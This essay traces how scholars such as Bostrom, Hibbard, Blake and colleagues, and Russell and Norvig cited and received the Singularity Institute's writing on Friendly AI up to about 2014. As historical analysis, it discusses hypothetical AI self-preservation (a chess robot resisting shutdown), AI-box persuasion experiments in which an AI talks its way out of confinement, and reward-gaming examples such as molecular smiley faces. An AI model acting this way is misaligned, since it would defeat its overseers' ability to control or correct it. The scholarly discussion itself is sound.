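# How scholars cited and received the Singularity Institute's writing before 2015

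## What the Singularity Institute published, and what counts as being cited

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit whose staff wrote, from 2000 onwards, about how people might build machines more intelligent than themselves without causing disaster. They published most of this writing online as informal documents, blog posts and mailing-list messages, without outside editing or review. Some university researchers read it and, by 2014, had cited it in the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a 2010 paper on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Readers need to know what the institute had published, and when, to judge what such authors took from it and whether they gave credit.

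Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. They told the tax authorities that its purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky, who held no university post, wrote nearly all of the early texts. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to California in 2005 and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. From about 2009 its papers also list other authors, including Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon and Nick Tarleton. Luke Muehlhauser came as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November, and wrote or co-wrote several of the institute's papers aimed at academics.

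The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that Singularity University had bought the Summit and that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion with the university. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013, then reissued the old texts under the new name. MIRI's edition of a 2001 document gives San Francisco as the place of publication, but the institute was still in Georgia that year, so a bibliography that lists San Francisco probably follows the reissue rather than the original web page.

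### Friendly AI, the intelligence explosion and CEV

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used his own term, "Friendly AI", for AI systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The term describes how such a system behaves and does not specify what design would produce that behaviour.

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the institute. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden 2023), a history of the field, quotes Good's passage and follows the idea into a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge that popularized the word "singularity". An author who discusses an intelligence explosion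 may therefore have taken the idea from Good or Vinge rather than from the institute.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposed goal for a very powerful AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted the AI to act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. The AI would act only where those improved wishes largely agree across humanity, and it would need much more agreement to steer the world towards one particular future than to prevent something.

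### What the institute put out

In its first years, the Institute mainly published long web documents. Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001 and version 1.0 in June. It is nearly book-length, with a glossary of more than forty pages and a set of questions and answers drawn from years of mailing-list arguments. Yudkowsky presented these texts as provisional. He opened the CEV document by warning that it was current as of May 2004 and that he expected a new insight to overtake it in late June. According to a note in the same paragraph, the insight took two days. Burden reports that Yudkowsky now considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. A scholar who cites one of these documents may be citing a position he had already dropped.

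A mailing list called SL4, which started in February 2000, ran alongside the documents. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of posts there that covered human reasoning, ethics and AI together. In late 2008 he and Hanson also debated on the blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky used his posts to launch LessWrong, a community blog, in February 2009, and he finished the main series, known as the Sequences, that April.

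MIRI's website lists 70 publications from 2001 to 2014. The list omits individual blog posts and several early web documents, so it covers only the more formal output. In the breakdown by type, anything first released as a report counts as a report, even if a journal or publisher later accepted it.

| Period | Reports, working papers, preprints | Conference papers | Book chapters | Journal and magazine articles | Total |
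|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2009 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 2010 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2011 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2012 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 2013 | 18 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| 2014 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The institute's first journal articles date from 2012. Early that year it was pleased with its progress. The LessWrong post *Three new papers on AI risk* lists five peer-reviewed publications by its fellows and associates from 2000 to 2011, and eight expected for 2012 alone. Publishers' delays then pushed four of the eight into later years, but four other papers were added, so the revised list for 2012 still had eight. Output did rise, but how steeply depends on which earlier papers are counted. The five exclude nine conference papers from 2009 and 2010 that appear on MIRI's own list. Including them brings the earlier total to fourteen over about eleven years, compared with eight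 in 2012.

Much of what followed was academic book chapters and short mathematical reports. *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2013 Springer volume, has twenty chapters. MIRI counts four of them as the work of its researchers and associates, including a shortened version of a chapter Yudkowsky had published in 2008. In April 2013 the institute announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics, and that December MIRI issued seven brief technical reports from a single workshop. Of the 70 items, 39 first came out as reports, working papers or preprints.

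### From a post to a footnote

Ideas usually reached print late. Someone raised a point on SL4 or a blog, and readers argued over it. A staff member then wrote it up for the institute's website. A version went into conference proceedings or an edited book, and an academic elsewhere cited the book.

In June 2012, Muehlhauser defended the institute's academic papers in a LessWrong debate about whether such papers were worth the trouble. He said most of them borrowed heavily from mailing-list discussions or LessWrong posts. He did not think to list original research among his reasons for writing them, because nearly all of the research happened in conversation and online. He did not specify which papers came from which posts, so this is a director's estimate, though few people were better placed to make one.

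Years could pass between a draft and its publication. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky announced a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", his theory of how a mind might be put together, on SL4 in April 2002, but the book that contains it came out in 2007. He wrote two chapters for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2005, and it was published in 2008. His 2008 debate with Hanson led to a 93-page report by Yudkowsky in 2013, and MIRI collected the posts as an e-book the same year. Anyone who dates these ideas by the printed volumes will put them three to five years late. A chapter drafted in 2005 and published in 2008, for example, would seem to come after an article from 2006.

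Some texts also appeared in more than one version. Kaj Sotala, later a research fellow, presented a paper at a European conference on computing and philosophy, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Self-skepticism* points readers to the extended version in a 2012 journal. A citation to the journal article gives the date as 2012, although Sotala had made part of the argument earlier.

The harder problem is that a published paper need not show where its argument came from. Yudkowsky's six-page *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) argues that no simple design will make an AI safe, and that the sensible course is for the machine to learn human values in detail. Contributors to the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* page call the complexity of human values a major theme of his writings, and he had discussed it at length in blog posts. Yet none of the paper's nine references is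 to a blog post. One is to an SL4 message by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, and another is to Tarleton's 2010 paper on CEV, though one might have expected Yudkowsky's original. If a philosopher learned the argument from the blog and cited the 2011 paper for it, she would credit the right person, but a citation count would not show the blog's influence. A search by title could also miss the paper, because MIRI lists it under a different title.

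Academics may have read one version of a work online and cited another that was formally published. According to the opening post of a 2011 LessWrong thread, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, articles on websites, including Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, seemed to get more attention than their journal counterparts. A commenter adds that academics take a point more seriously once they can cite it from a published paper, wherever they first came across it. These are impressions from people close to the institute, and nobody in the thread measured either effect.

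The institute also influenced some scholars through collaboration rather than through a text. The same 2011 post mentions that Shulman was collaborating with established academics and influencing their work. According to a reply in the thread, his name had usually appeared in the acknowledgements of the resulting papers. Citation indexes do not record acknowledgements, so only someone who opens the papers can see this kind of influence.

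### Kinds of reception

A citation count alone combines very different kinds of citation. In an *engaged citation*, the author states what the source claims and then uses, tests or disputes it. Hostile criticism counts as engaged if the critic gives reasons. In a *passing citation*, the author names the source only as an example or as further reading. *Dismissal* means that an author mentions the institute's work, or its central claim, and rejects it without addressing the argument.

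*Parallel discovery* means that two authors reached the same idea independently or took it from a common older source. In the institute's writing, the older source is often easy to overlook because Yudkowsky seldom named one. Philosophers had long discussed what a person would want if fully informed, but the CEV document contains no citations, as Muehlhauser admitted in the 2012 debate. A later philosopher whose ideal resembles CEV may have started from that literature rather than from CEV.

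*Uncredited use*, the most serious of the possible findings, means that an author had access to an earlier text, used a specific idea from it and did not cite it. Resemblance alone cannot establish this, and four conditions must all be met.

1. There is an earlier public text, with a date that a web archive or mailing-list record can confirm. This rules out private conversation, even though much of the institute's thinking took place there.
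2. The later author makes the same specific claim. "Advanced AI could be dangerous" is far too general. In the CEV document Yudkowsky imagines an AI that people have trained to make humans smile, and that goes on to cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces. An example as particular as that would qualify.
3. There is evidence of access. The later author might have commented on the post, corresponded with its writer, or cited a neighbouring text.
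4. The later author cites neither the text nor any later version of it. An acknowledgement that thanks the earlier writer without naming the text is a borderline case, since readers can see the contact but cannot tell what passed between the two.

A case that meets all four conditions shows that credit is missing, but not that anyone acted in bad faith. The writer may have forgotten where they read something, or an editor may have cut a reference to a website.

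In an invented example, a blogger argues in 2007 that an AI given the task of shortening hospital waiting lists would find it easiest to discourage sick people from registering. A philosopher comments on the post in 2008. In 2011 she publishes a journal article with the same hospital, trick and moral, but doesn't refer to the post. This meets all four conditions for uncredited use.

Without the comment or any other sign that she knew the blog, the third condition fails. She may have thought of the hospital example herself, or both writers may have taken it from older work on how managers game official targets, so the case stays open without further evidence. If her article says only that machines may pursue their targets in unwelcome ways, the second condition fails, because thousands of people have had that thought. If the blogger had put the hospital example in a 2009 book chapter, and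 her article cites and discusses that chapter, hers is an engaged citation even if she first read the example in the post.

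## 2001 to 2009: the first academic readers of the web documents

Few academics wrote about *Creating Friendly AI* or the CEV document in the years after Yudkowsky put them online. His first named supporters came from outside the universities. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, and K. Eric Drexler, who chaired the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Scholarly citations followed in 2002, when Bostrom referred to *Creating Friendly AI* in an article on human extinction.

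### Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003

In "Existential Risks", published in the online *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, Bostrom warned that programmers might mistakenly turn a subgoal into a machine's overriding goal. In his example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to a 2001 draft of *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis.

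The reference fits, because version 1.0 has a section on a failure that Yudkowsky named "subgoal stomp", and elsewhere it describes an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky argued that everyone who hears this story knows at once that the AI has behaved badly, so if programmers could build an AI that fully understood that judgement, they might not have to compromise on its design. Bostrom repeated the danger but left out this hopeful conclusion. He did not describe Yudkowsky's design either, so his readers would learn that the document existed but not what it recommended.

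Bostrom came closer to the institute's own programme in his conference-volume paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003). He recommended friendliness as the top goal for a superintelligence, and his references include *Creating Friendly AI*. He also cited Yudkowsky's web page on the "AI box" experiments, role-plays in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried, by typed messages, to persuade a human to let it out. Bostrom treated these as preliminary evidence that confinement might fail, but the evidence was weak because Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret.

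Richard Posner, an American federal judge, also discussed superintelligent machines in *Catastrophe* (2004), and J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, analysed self-improving AI in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2007. Either man could have started from Good or Vinge, so the overlap with Yudkowsky's writing doesn't by itself show that they had read him.

### Hibbard's critiques

Bill Hibbard, who worked on computer visualization at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, read the documents much more closely and had his own proposal to defend. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that designers should instead give machines emotions, above all love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learned recognition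 into more powerful machines as their source of reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat behaviour that earns it reward. The text appeared in February 2001, two months before the first draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, and he does not mention the institute in it.

Two years later, Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) raised four objections to *Creating Friendly AI* and to the Guidelines, a short list of recommendations that accompanied it. He posted them to SL4 and another mailing list, and Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003).

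Hibbard's first complaint was about politics. He expected corporations to build AIs that valued profit and governments to build AIs that valued power, so he thought only a mass movement and a regulator could protect everyone else. He quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress produced would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky held his position, arguing that people were far more likely to destroy the world by accident than on purpose, and that nobody with the understanding to build a Friendly AI would waste it on anything "so small and mean". He thought they disagreed because Hibbard expected many AIs to gain influence gradually, while Yudkowsky himself worried about one that would improve itself very quickly.

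Yudkowsky conceded more about the design itself. Hibbard objected that the Guidelines depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a wealthy builder could define them to suit itself. He added that only a superintelligence would know people well enough to apply Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness, which left open what values would guide the machine until then. Yudkowsky agreed that the document was "confessedly incomplete" and that the theory would remain unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. He said a young AI should stay out of the real world in the meantime. He rejected only the last objection, that Bayesian reasoning (revising beliefs by the rules of probability) could not produce intelligence without reinforcement learning. He thought reinforcement learning followed from Bayesian reasoning.

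Hibbard read the documents accurately. He cited passages by section number, and Yudkowsky disputed none of his quotations. MIRI's reissue renumbered the sections, so section 4.2.1, on regulation, is now 6.2.1. The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation for safe AI, which he did.

Hibbard was less reliable on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he considered it an improvement because Yudkowsky no longer relied on undefined words. He then asked what would happen if humanity's improved wishes never converged. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to fail "visibly and safely" in that case, but Hibbard noted that this would not stop other groups from building a superintelligence some other way, which is a fair criticism of CEV as a plan for the world.

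Hibbard wrongly described CEV as similar to his own scheme of measuring everyone's happiness and combining the results. Yudkowsky's standard was people's improved wishes, not their happiness. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would be happier with box B, but Yudkowsky gives this as only one of four explanations for why giving him box A doesn't help him. The two standards can conflict, since an AI that maximizes happiness might drug people who, on reflection, would hate to be drugged. Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of fixing a "final" state for humanity, although the CEV document allows the improved wishes to rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

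### The argument over smiling faces

In June 2006 Yudkowsky posted drafts of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* and invited corrections. One chapter used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky criticized the proposal with the smiley-face example from his CEV document, asking whether Hibbard's machine would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Alongside the quotation, Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army, which he repeated two years later in the blog post *Magical Categories*. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorts another 100 photographs correctly, but in the army's own tests it does no better than chance. The photographers took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky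 never found an original source and warned that the story might be untrue.

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that he had never proposed that kind of network. He wrote that a real superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by molecular smiley faces. He also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an idea that Hibbard had already replaced in a 2004 paper, which dropped the hard-wiring in favour of continual learning. One set of processes would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and another would learn how to make people happy. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, put the main objection more sharply, saying that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

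In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that an AI does not check its code and hand it back if the programmers have made a mistake, because "The AI *is* the code." While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it can manufacture smiley faces, the programmers' frowns come too late to correct it.

*Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes at length a second reply in which Yudkowsky distinguished an AI's ability to tell two things apart from its ability to sort them as its maker would wish. In his example, an AI is trained on three human smiles, marked positive, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked negative. It later encounters molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts only human smiles as positive fits every training example, but so does a rule that also counts the smiley faces. The AI can tell a smiley face from a person,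 but the training examples do not determine which rule it has learned.

The 2008 post adds a calculation for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images and 2^(2^65536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Each new labelled image rules out half of the remaining divisions. Even a billion labels would leave an unimaginably large number, so the learner's built-in preferences among rules have to determine which one it uses.

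Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". He still thought that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn the human consensus, and that people very clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. Yudkowsky had already answered that such an AI might fill the world with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

Yudkowsky had the better argument in this exchange. The contradiction Hibbard saw disappears once we separate what an AI knows from what it values. An AI could know exactly what people mean by a smile and still pursue whatever its reward mechanism counts as one. The 2004 design has the same difficulty with "agreement" instead of "smile". But Yudkowsky showed only that this failure was possible and that Hibbard had no way to rule it out. He did not demonstrate in general that reinforcement learning must fail, as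 Hibbard had asked him to do.

He was not entirely fair to the source either. He told Hibbard he had chosen the passage because it came from a peer-reviewed AI journal. *Goodbye* (Hibbard 2003) shows that it came from Hibbard's regular column in *Computer Graphics*, a publication for graphics specialists. The quotation also ends just before Hibbard warns that a machine told to maximize average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. Hibbard had noticed a failure of the same general kind before the institute published anything on Friendly AI.

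Yudkowsky offered Hibbard a footnote, and the published chapter includes one that links to Hibbard's reply and summarizes the 2004 design. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky again cited the column and the mailing-list exchange, but dated the exchange to 2004 instead of 2006. Relations later improved, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard discussed the dangers of AI publicly in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). According to Hibbard's chronology in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he wrote a note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column" in September 2012, then won an institute prize for a safety paper and became one of the institute's research associates in December.

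### "Why 'Friendly AI' won't work"

In 2008 Blake, Stahl and Fairweather challenged *Creating Friendly AI* in *Robot Ethics*, a paper for ETHICOMP, a conference on computer ethics. They begin with a premise that they share with the institute and report correctly: human values come largely from our evolutionary history, so we should not expect a machine without that history to share them.

They then describe Yudkowsky's remedy as giving AIs goals and values such as sympathy towards humanity, which is only partly right. He did want designers to shape an AI's goals, but he wrote that the word "Friendly" did not imply a copy of human friendship instincts. He also wanted much more than a fixed instruction to feel sympathy. He hoped for an AI that would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what acting well required.

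Blake and colleagues also worry that an AI that can change its own programming might pursue some of its goals by changing others. In the CEV document, Yudkowsky had listed keeping a goal stable through self-modification as the first requirement of Friendly AI. He called this relatively straightforward in theory, but gave no proof there. Burden describes a related argument by Stephen Omohundro, also from 2008, that goal-seeking systems will tend to resist changes to their goals because a system with a new goal is less likely to achieve its present one. This argument works well for an AI with one goal. For an AI with several conflicting goals, their worry still applies, because one goal may be easier to achieve if another is removed.

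Their central premise is that a truly alien AI would have its own values, and would discard "artificially inserted directives" first when the two conflicted. Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard also applies here. If the AI is its code, it has no earlier nature to rebel against what the programmers wrote. In the 2008 post he called it a novice's mistake to think of Friendly AI as coercing a machine that has its own desires. The reply is weaker for a machine that learns, since training can produce goals nobody intended, as Yudkowsky had argued about the smiling faces.

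Blake and colleagues claim that values come from a being's nature, and conclude that we should build AIs with natures like ours, as social beings whom we treat as equals. They admit this would guarantee nothing. In the CEV document, Yudkowsky had distinguished "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we wish we were. A machine modelled on humans might inherit cruelty along with sympathy. Blake and colleagues' objection that an AI can delete a directive also applies to their own proposal, because such an AI could presumably edit its social nature too.

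The paper engages with a position that Yudkowsky had already abandoned. Its three references are an earlier paper by Blake, *Creating Friendly AI*, and its companion document on AI design. It does not cite the CEV document. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and could not think offhand of a positive proposal in it that he would still call correct. Academics continued to cite the document, including Chalmers in 2010.

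### Friendly AI in machine ethics

*Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, is the best-known early book on machine ethics, the study of how to build moral decision-making into machines. It is mainly about robots and software that engineers might build fairly soon. Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI has a marginal place in it, though that work would seem to belong in the field. In a later chapter summarizing the book, Wallach and Allen responded to the objection that they had not given the work on a friendly singularity its due, according to the LessWrong post *allen wallach on friendly ai*.

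Allen (2011) remained sceptical about the singularity and wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* that "friendly A.I." would need considerable scientific progress on several fronts. Yudkowsky would have agreed that such progress was needed. But Allen also described optimists who believed in the singularity as expecting the resulting machines to be essentially friendly. Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* because he thought friendliness would not come by default, so Allen's description is a poor guide to the institute's position.

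The scholars who clearly used the institute's documents in this period were philosophers, computer ethicists and a visualization scientist. Personal contact mattered for Hibbard and Bostrom, who returned to the documents most. Hibbard argued with Yudkowsky on shared mailing lists. Bostrom's 2002 article thanks Brian Atkins, one of the institute's founders, for comments, and Bostrom later co-edited the book that included Yudkowsky's chapters. Blake and colleagues cite the institute's two documents as web pages and mention no contact with Yudkowsky. Apart from *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press published, these works appeared in places where a web document was an acceptable source, such as a young online journal, conference volumes and, in Hibbard's case, his own website. None of these scholars discussed Friendly AI in a leading journal of AI or philosophy.

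## 2008 to 2009: the Oxford book chapter and the Russell and Norvig textbook

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in the third edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2009). It was one of his two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Readers could get the chapter without buying the book because Yudkowsky offered a draft on his website, free to copy (Yudkowsky 2008).

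### What Yudkowsky argued in the chapter

In an August draft, Yudkowsky (2006) began by warning that people decide too early that they understand AI, partly because they picture it as a person. He gave the example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if an insect would find her attractive. He also described an experiment in which people heard stories about "Uncomp", a computer with sensors covering the whole Earth. They knew it was nothing like a human but still tended to imagine it with human limits. Yudkowsky thought that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He therefore saw little sense in asking what "AIs" in general would want. Designers would have to choose a particular design whose effects they had good reason to expect to be beneficial.

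Yudkowsky also distinguished what an AI could do from what it would choose to do. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, he wrote, but that does not mean the future will be full of them. He used the same distinction to answer a common objection to Friendly AI, that a machine able to rewrite its own code would remove any friendliness its makers had put there. He wrote that he could take a pill that made him enjoy murder, but would refuse it because he did not want people to die. An AI might still change its goals by mistake. He suggested that it could check each change by formal proof, much as engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors, but he did not develop the idea.

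Yudkowsky illustrated his argument about speed with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer, and nothing dramatic happened until the pile passed the threshold at which each splitting atom set off, on average, at least one more. Yudkowsky compared this with an AI whose improvements help it find further improvements. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 more on average, the total is 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² and so on, or about 1,667 improvements. At 1.0006 the sum has no limit. A very small change in the AI's design could therefore make the difference between slow progress and an intelligence explosion. The comparison shows how a sudden jump could happen, but it isn't evidence that real AI research has such a threshold, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no precise calculation.

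Yudkowsky wanted researchers to solve Friendly AI before anyone built a general AI, because an AI's intelligence might jump without much warning. He thought faster computers would not help, since they make it easier to build an AI that nobody understands.

Much of this was already public. Yudkowsky had used the name "Friendly AI" in his 2001 report, *Creating Friendly AI*, where he also analysed how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's. The molecular smiley faces came from the CEV document, and the intelligence explosion came from Good, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. But the draft's reference list includes two works by Hibbard and two by Bostrom, and none of Yudkowsky's own web documents. A student who followed the textbook's reference to the chapter, and then the chapter's references, would not find *Creating Friendly AI* or the CEV document, and would probably date the idea of Friendly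 AI to 2008 instead of 2001.

### Where the textbook mentions him

The first mention is on page 27, in the opening chapter's history of the field. A 2011 LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, reproduces the passage. Russell and Norvig describe researchers who want to return to the early goal of human-level AI, and others who look for one algorithm that could learn and act in any environment. They add that making sure the result is "really Friendly AI" is also a concern, and cite Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro together in passing, without explaining what either man argued. The passage still put Yudkowsky's term, with its capital F, in a book that, according to the post, 1,200 universities used.

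Russell and Norvig return to the subject in section 26.3, on the ethics and risks of AI. Five of the six risks there get one or two paragraphs each: lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, people losing their sense of being unique, harmful uses of AI, and a loss of accountability. The sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages.

The institute can take little credit for that allocation. Russell and Norvig had already listed human extinction among the risks in their second edition (2003), where they also discussed Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's chapter cited those pages as a rare exception to AI researchers' silence on the subject. Russell (2019) recalls in *Human Compatible* that the first edition (1995) ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which pointed to both good and bad outcomes.

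Most of the three and a half pages are also about other people's ideas. Russell and Norvig name three ways in which an AI could be more dangerous than ordinary software. It might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile-defence system reports an attack that isn't happening. Its makers might give it the wrong utility function, the rule that scores possible outcomes and so determines which the AI prefers. Or its learning might lead to behaviour that nobody intended, which they consider the most serious danger.

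Russell and Norvig's example of a wrong utility function is an AI designed to minimize human suffering that does so by killing everyone. This resembles Hibbard's 2001 warning about maximizing average happiness. But the philosopher R. N. Smart made much the same objection in 1958 to the moral view that only reducing suffering matters, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Russell and Norvig took the example from anyone in the institute's circle.

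Yudkowsky gets one paragraph, after Good, the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Omohundro follows him.

### Omohundro's chess machine

In 2008 Omohundro, who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, presented *The basic AI drives* (2008) at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. For example, advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless their makers take care to prevent it. In the accompanying talk, reproduced in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he said that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless someone designs it very carefully. The robot can't win games while it is off, so staying on serves its goal even though nobody told it to value its own survival.

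Russell and Norvig correctly summarize this as the hypothesis that even an innocuous chess program could endanger society. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) later objected that the algorithms people use for a particular problem have no meaning outside the set of possibilities in which their designers defined the goal. An ordinary chess program searches board positions. More computing power lets it search more positions but doesn't give it a representation of a plug or of a person about to pull it.

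That is right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro had in mind a system that can reason about the world and about itself. Russell and Norvig partly allow for the difference by calling for safeguards only where a program can "learn and alter itself". This condition is still too loose, because a program that learns only from its own games can improve enormously without modeling anything except chess.

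In the same paragraph, Russell and Norvig credit Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, with the story of an AI that takes over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky had told a version of it in *Creating Friendly AI*. They give no date or source for Minsky's remark, so a reader cannot tell which version is older. Because they name Minsky as their source, this isn't uncredited use of Yudkowsky's writing.

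### The paraphrase beside the chapter

Russell and Norvig state Yudkowsky's claims and discuss them, but their summary is uneven.

| Russell and Norvig | Yudkowsky's chapter | Match |
|---|---|---|
| He gives more detail on how to design a Friendly AI | He mostly describes ways to fail, and sketches one design idea without developing it | Overstated |
| Friendliness is a desire not to harm humans | He considers this indispensable, but wants an AI whose effects are positively good | Partial |
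| Designers should build friendliness in from the start | He says they cannot add it to a finished design | Accurate |
| Designers should recognize that their designs may be flawed | He warns that they may misunderstand their code or aim at the wrong thing | Accurate |
| The robot will learn and evolve | He expects an AI to rewrite itself, but thinks evolutionary programming unsuitable for Friendly AI | Partial |
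| The challenge is mechanism design, with checks and balances | He wants the first very powerful AI to have the right goals | Absent |
| Utility functions must stay friendly as the systems change | He wants self-improvement to preserve a stable target | Accurate |
| A static utility function will not do | He objects to fixing decisions in advance, and wants the goal to stay stable | Different |

The last row refers to Yudkowsky's example of a programmer who builds an AI to establish communism because he expects communism to make people happier. The programmer has made the means, rather than the end, the AI's goal. If communism turns out to make people miserable, the AI will establish it anyway, because it has no way to reconsider. An AI with the goal of making people better off could learn the facts and change its plan without changing its goal.

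Russell and Norvig worried about the goal itself. In their example, if someone in 1800 had given a very powerful AI the morals of the day, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote away from women. Learning more facts might not correct its goals. They also worried about an AI that could revise its values. It might notice that humans kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and decide that killing humans is acceptable for the same reason.

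Neither example is in the chapter, but both are good and expose a gap in it. Yudkowsky did not explain in the chapter how a stable goal should allow for moral progress. He had proposed an answer four years earlier in CEV, based on people's improved wishes, but he left it out, and Russell and Norvig did not mention it.

### "Mechanism design" and "checks and balances"

In economics, mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that players who pursue their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. In one kind of sealed-bid auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Nobody can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them, so the item goes to whoever values it most. Applied to AI, the idea suggests a world of many systems, each with its own interests, under rules that keep any of them from doing great harm.

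A commenter on the 2011 LessWrong post doubted that Yudkowsky had said anything of the kind. Another replied that the book was an introduction for students and that its authors weren't trying to be technically correct in every term. The first commenter objected that Russell and Norvig had spent five pages on mechanism design in section 17.6, and that American students learn about checks and balances in high school. He concluded that the authors had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without drawing attention to it. He added that if they disagreed, he tended to side with them, because Yudkowsky dismissed solutions with many agents too quickly.

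The commenter was right about the chapter, in which Yudkowsky argued that if an AI is looking for ways around its own safeguards, the design has already failed. He argued that programmers should not rely on watching the AI, threatening it or controlling its rewards, because a more intelligent machine could get past all of these. A balance among many AIs would protect people only if no single one could cause a catastrophe, and he thought a sudden jump in intelligence would probably let the first AI do so.

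Yudkowsky considered an easier world, in which human institutions could reliably tell Friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the Friendly ones power that people could take back. He also wrote that if no sharp jump came, it should be possible to switch to a plan for making most AIs Friendly. A quick reader might take this passage for checks and balances, but it was his fallback, while the textbook presents it, or something like it, as the central challenge.

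Russell and Norvig may therefore have simply misread the chapter, perhaps because of the word "evolve". But they accurately reported several of its other claims, including the need for goals that survive self-modification, so they had evidently read it with some care. It is less likely that they were simplifying for students, because simplifying usually means replacing a technical term with a plain one, and they introduced a technical term that Yudkowsky had not used.

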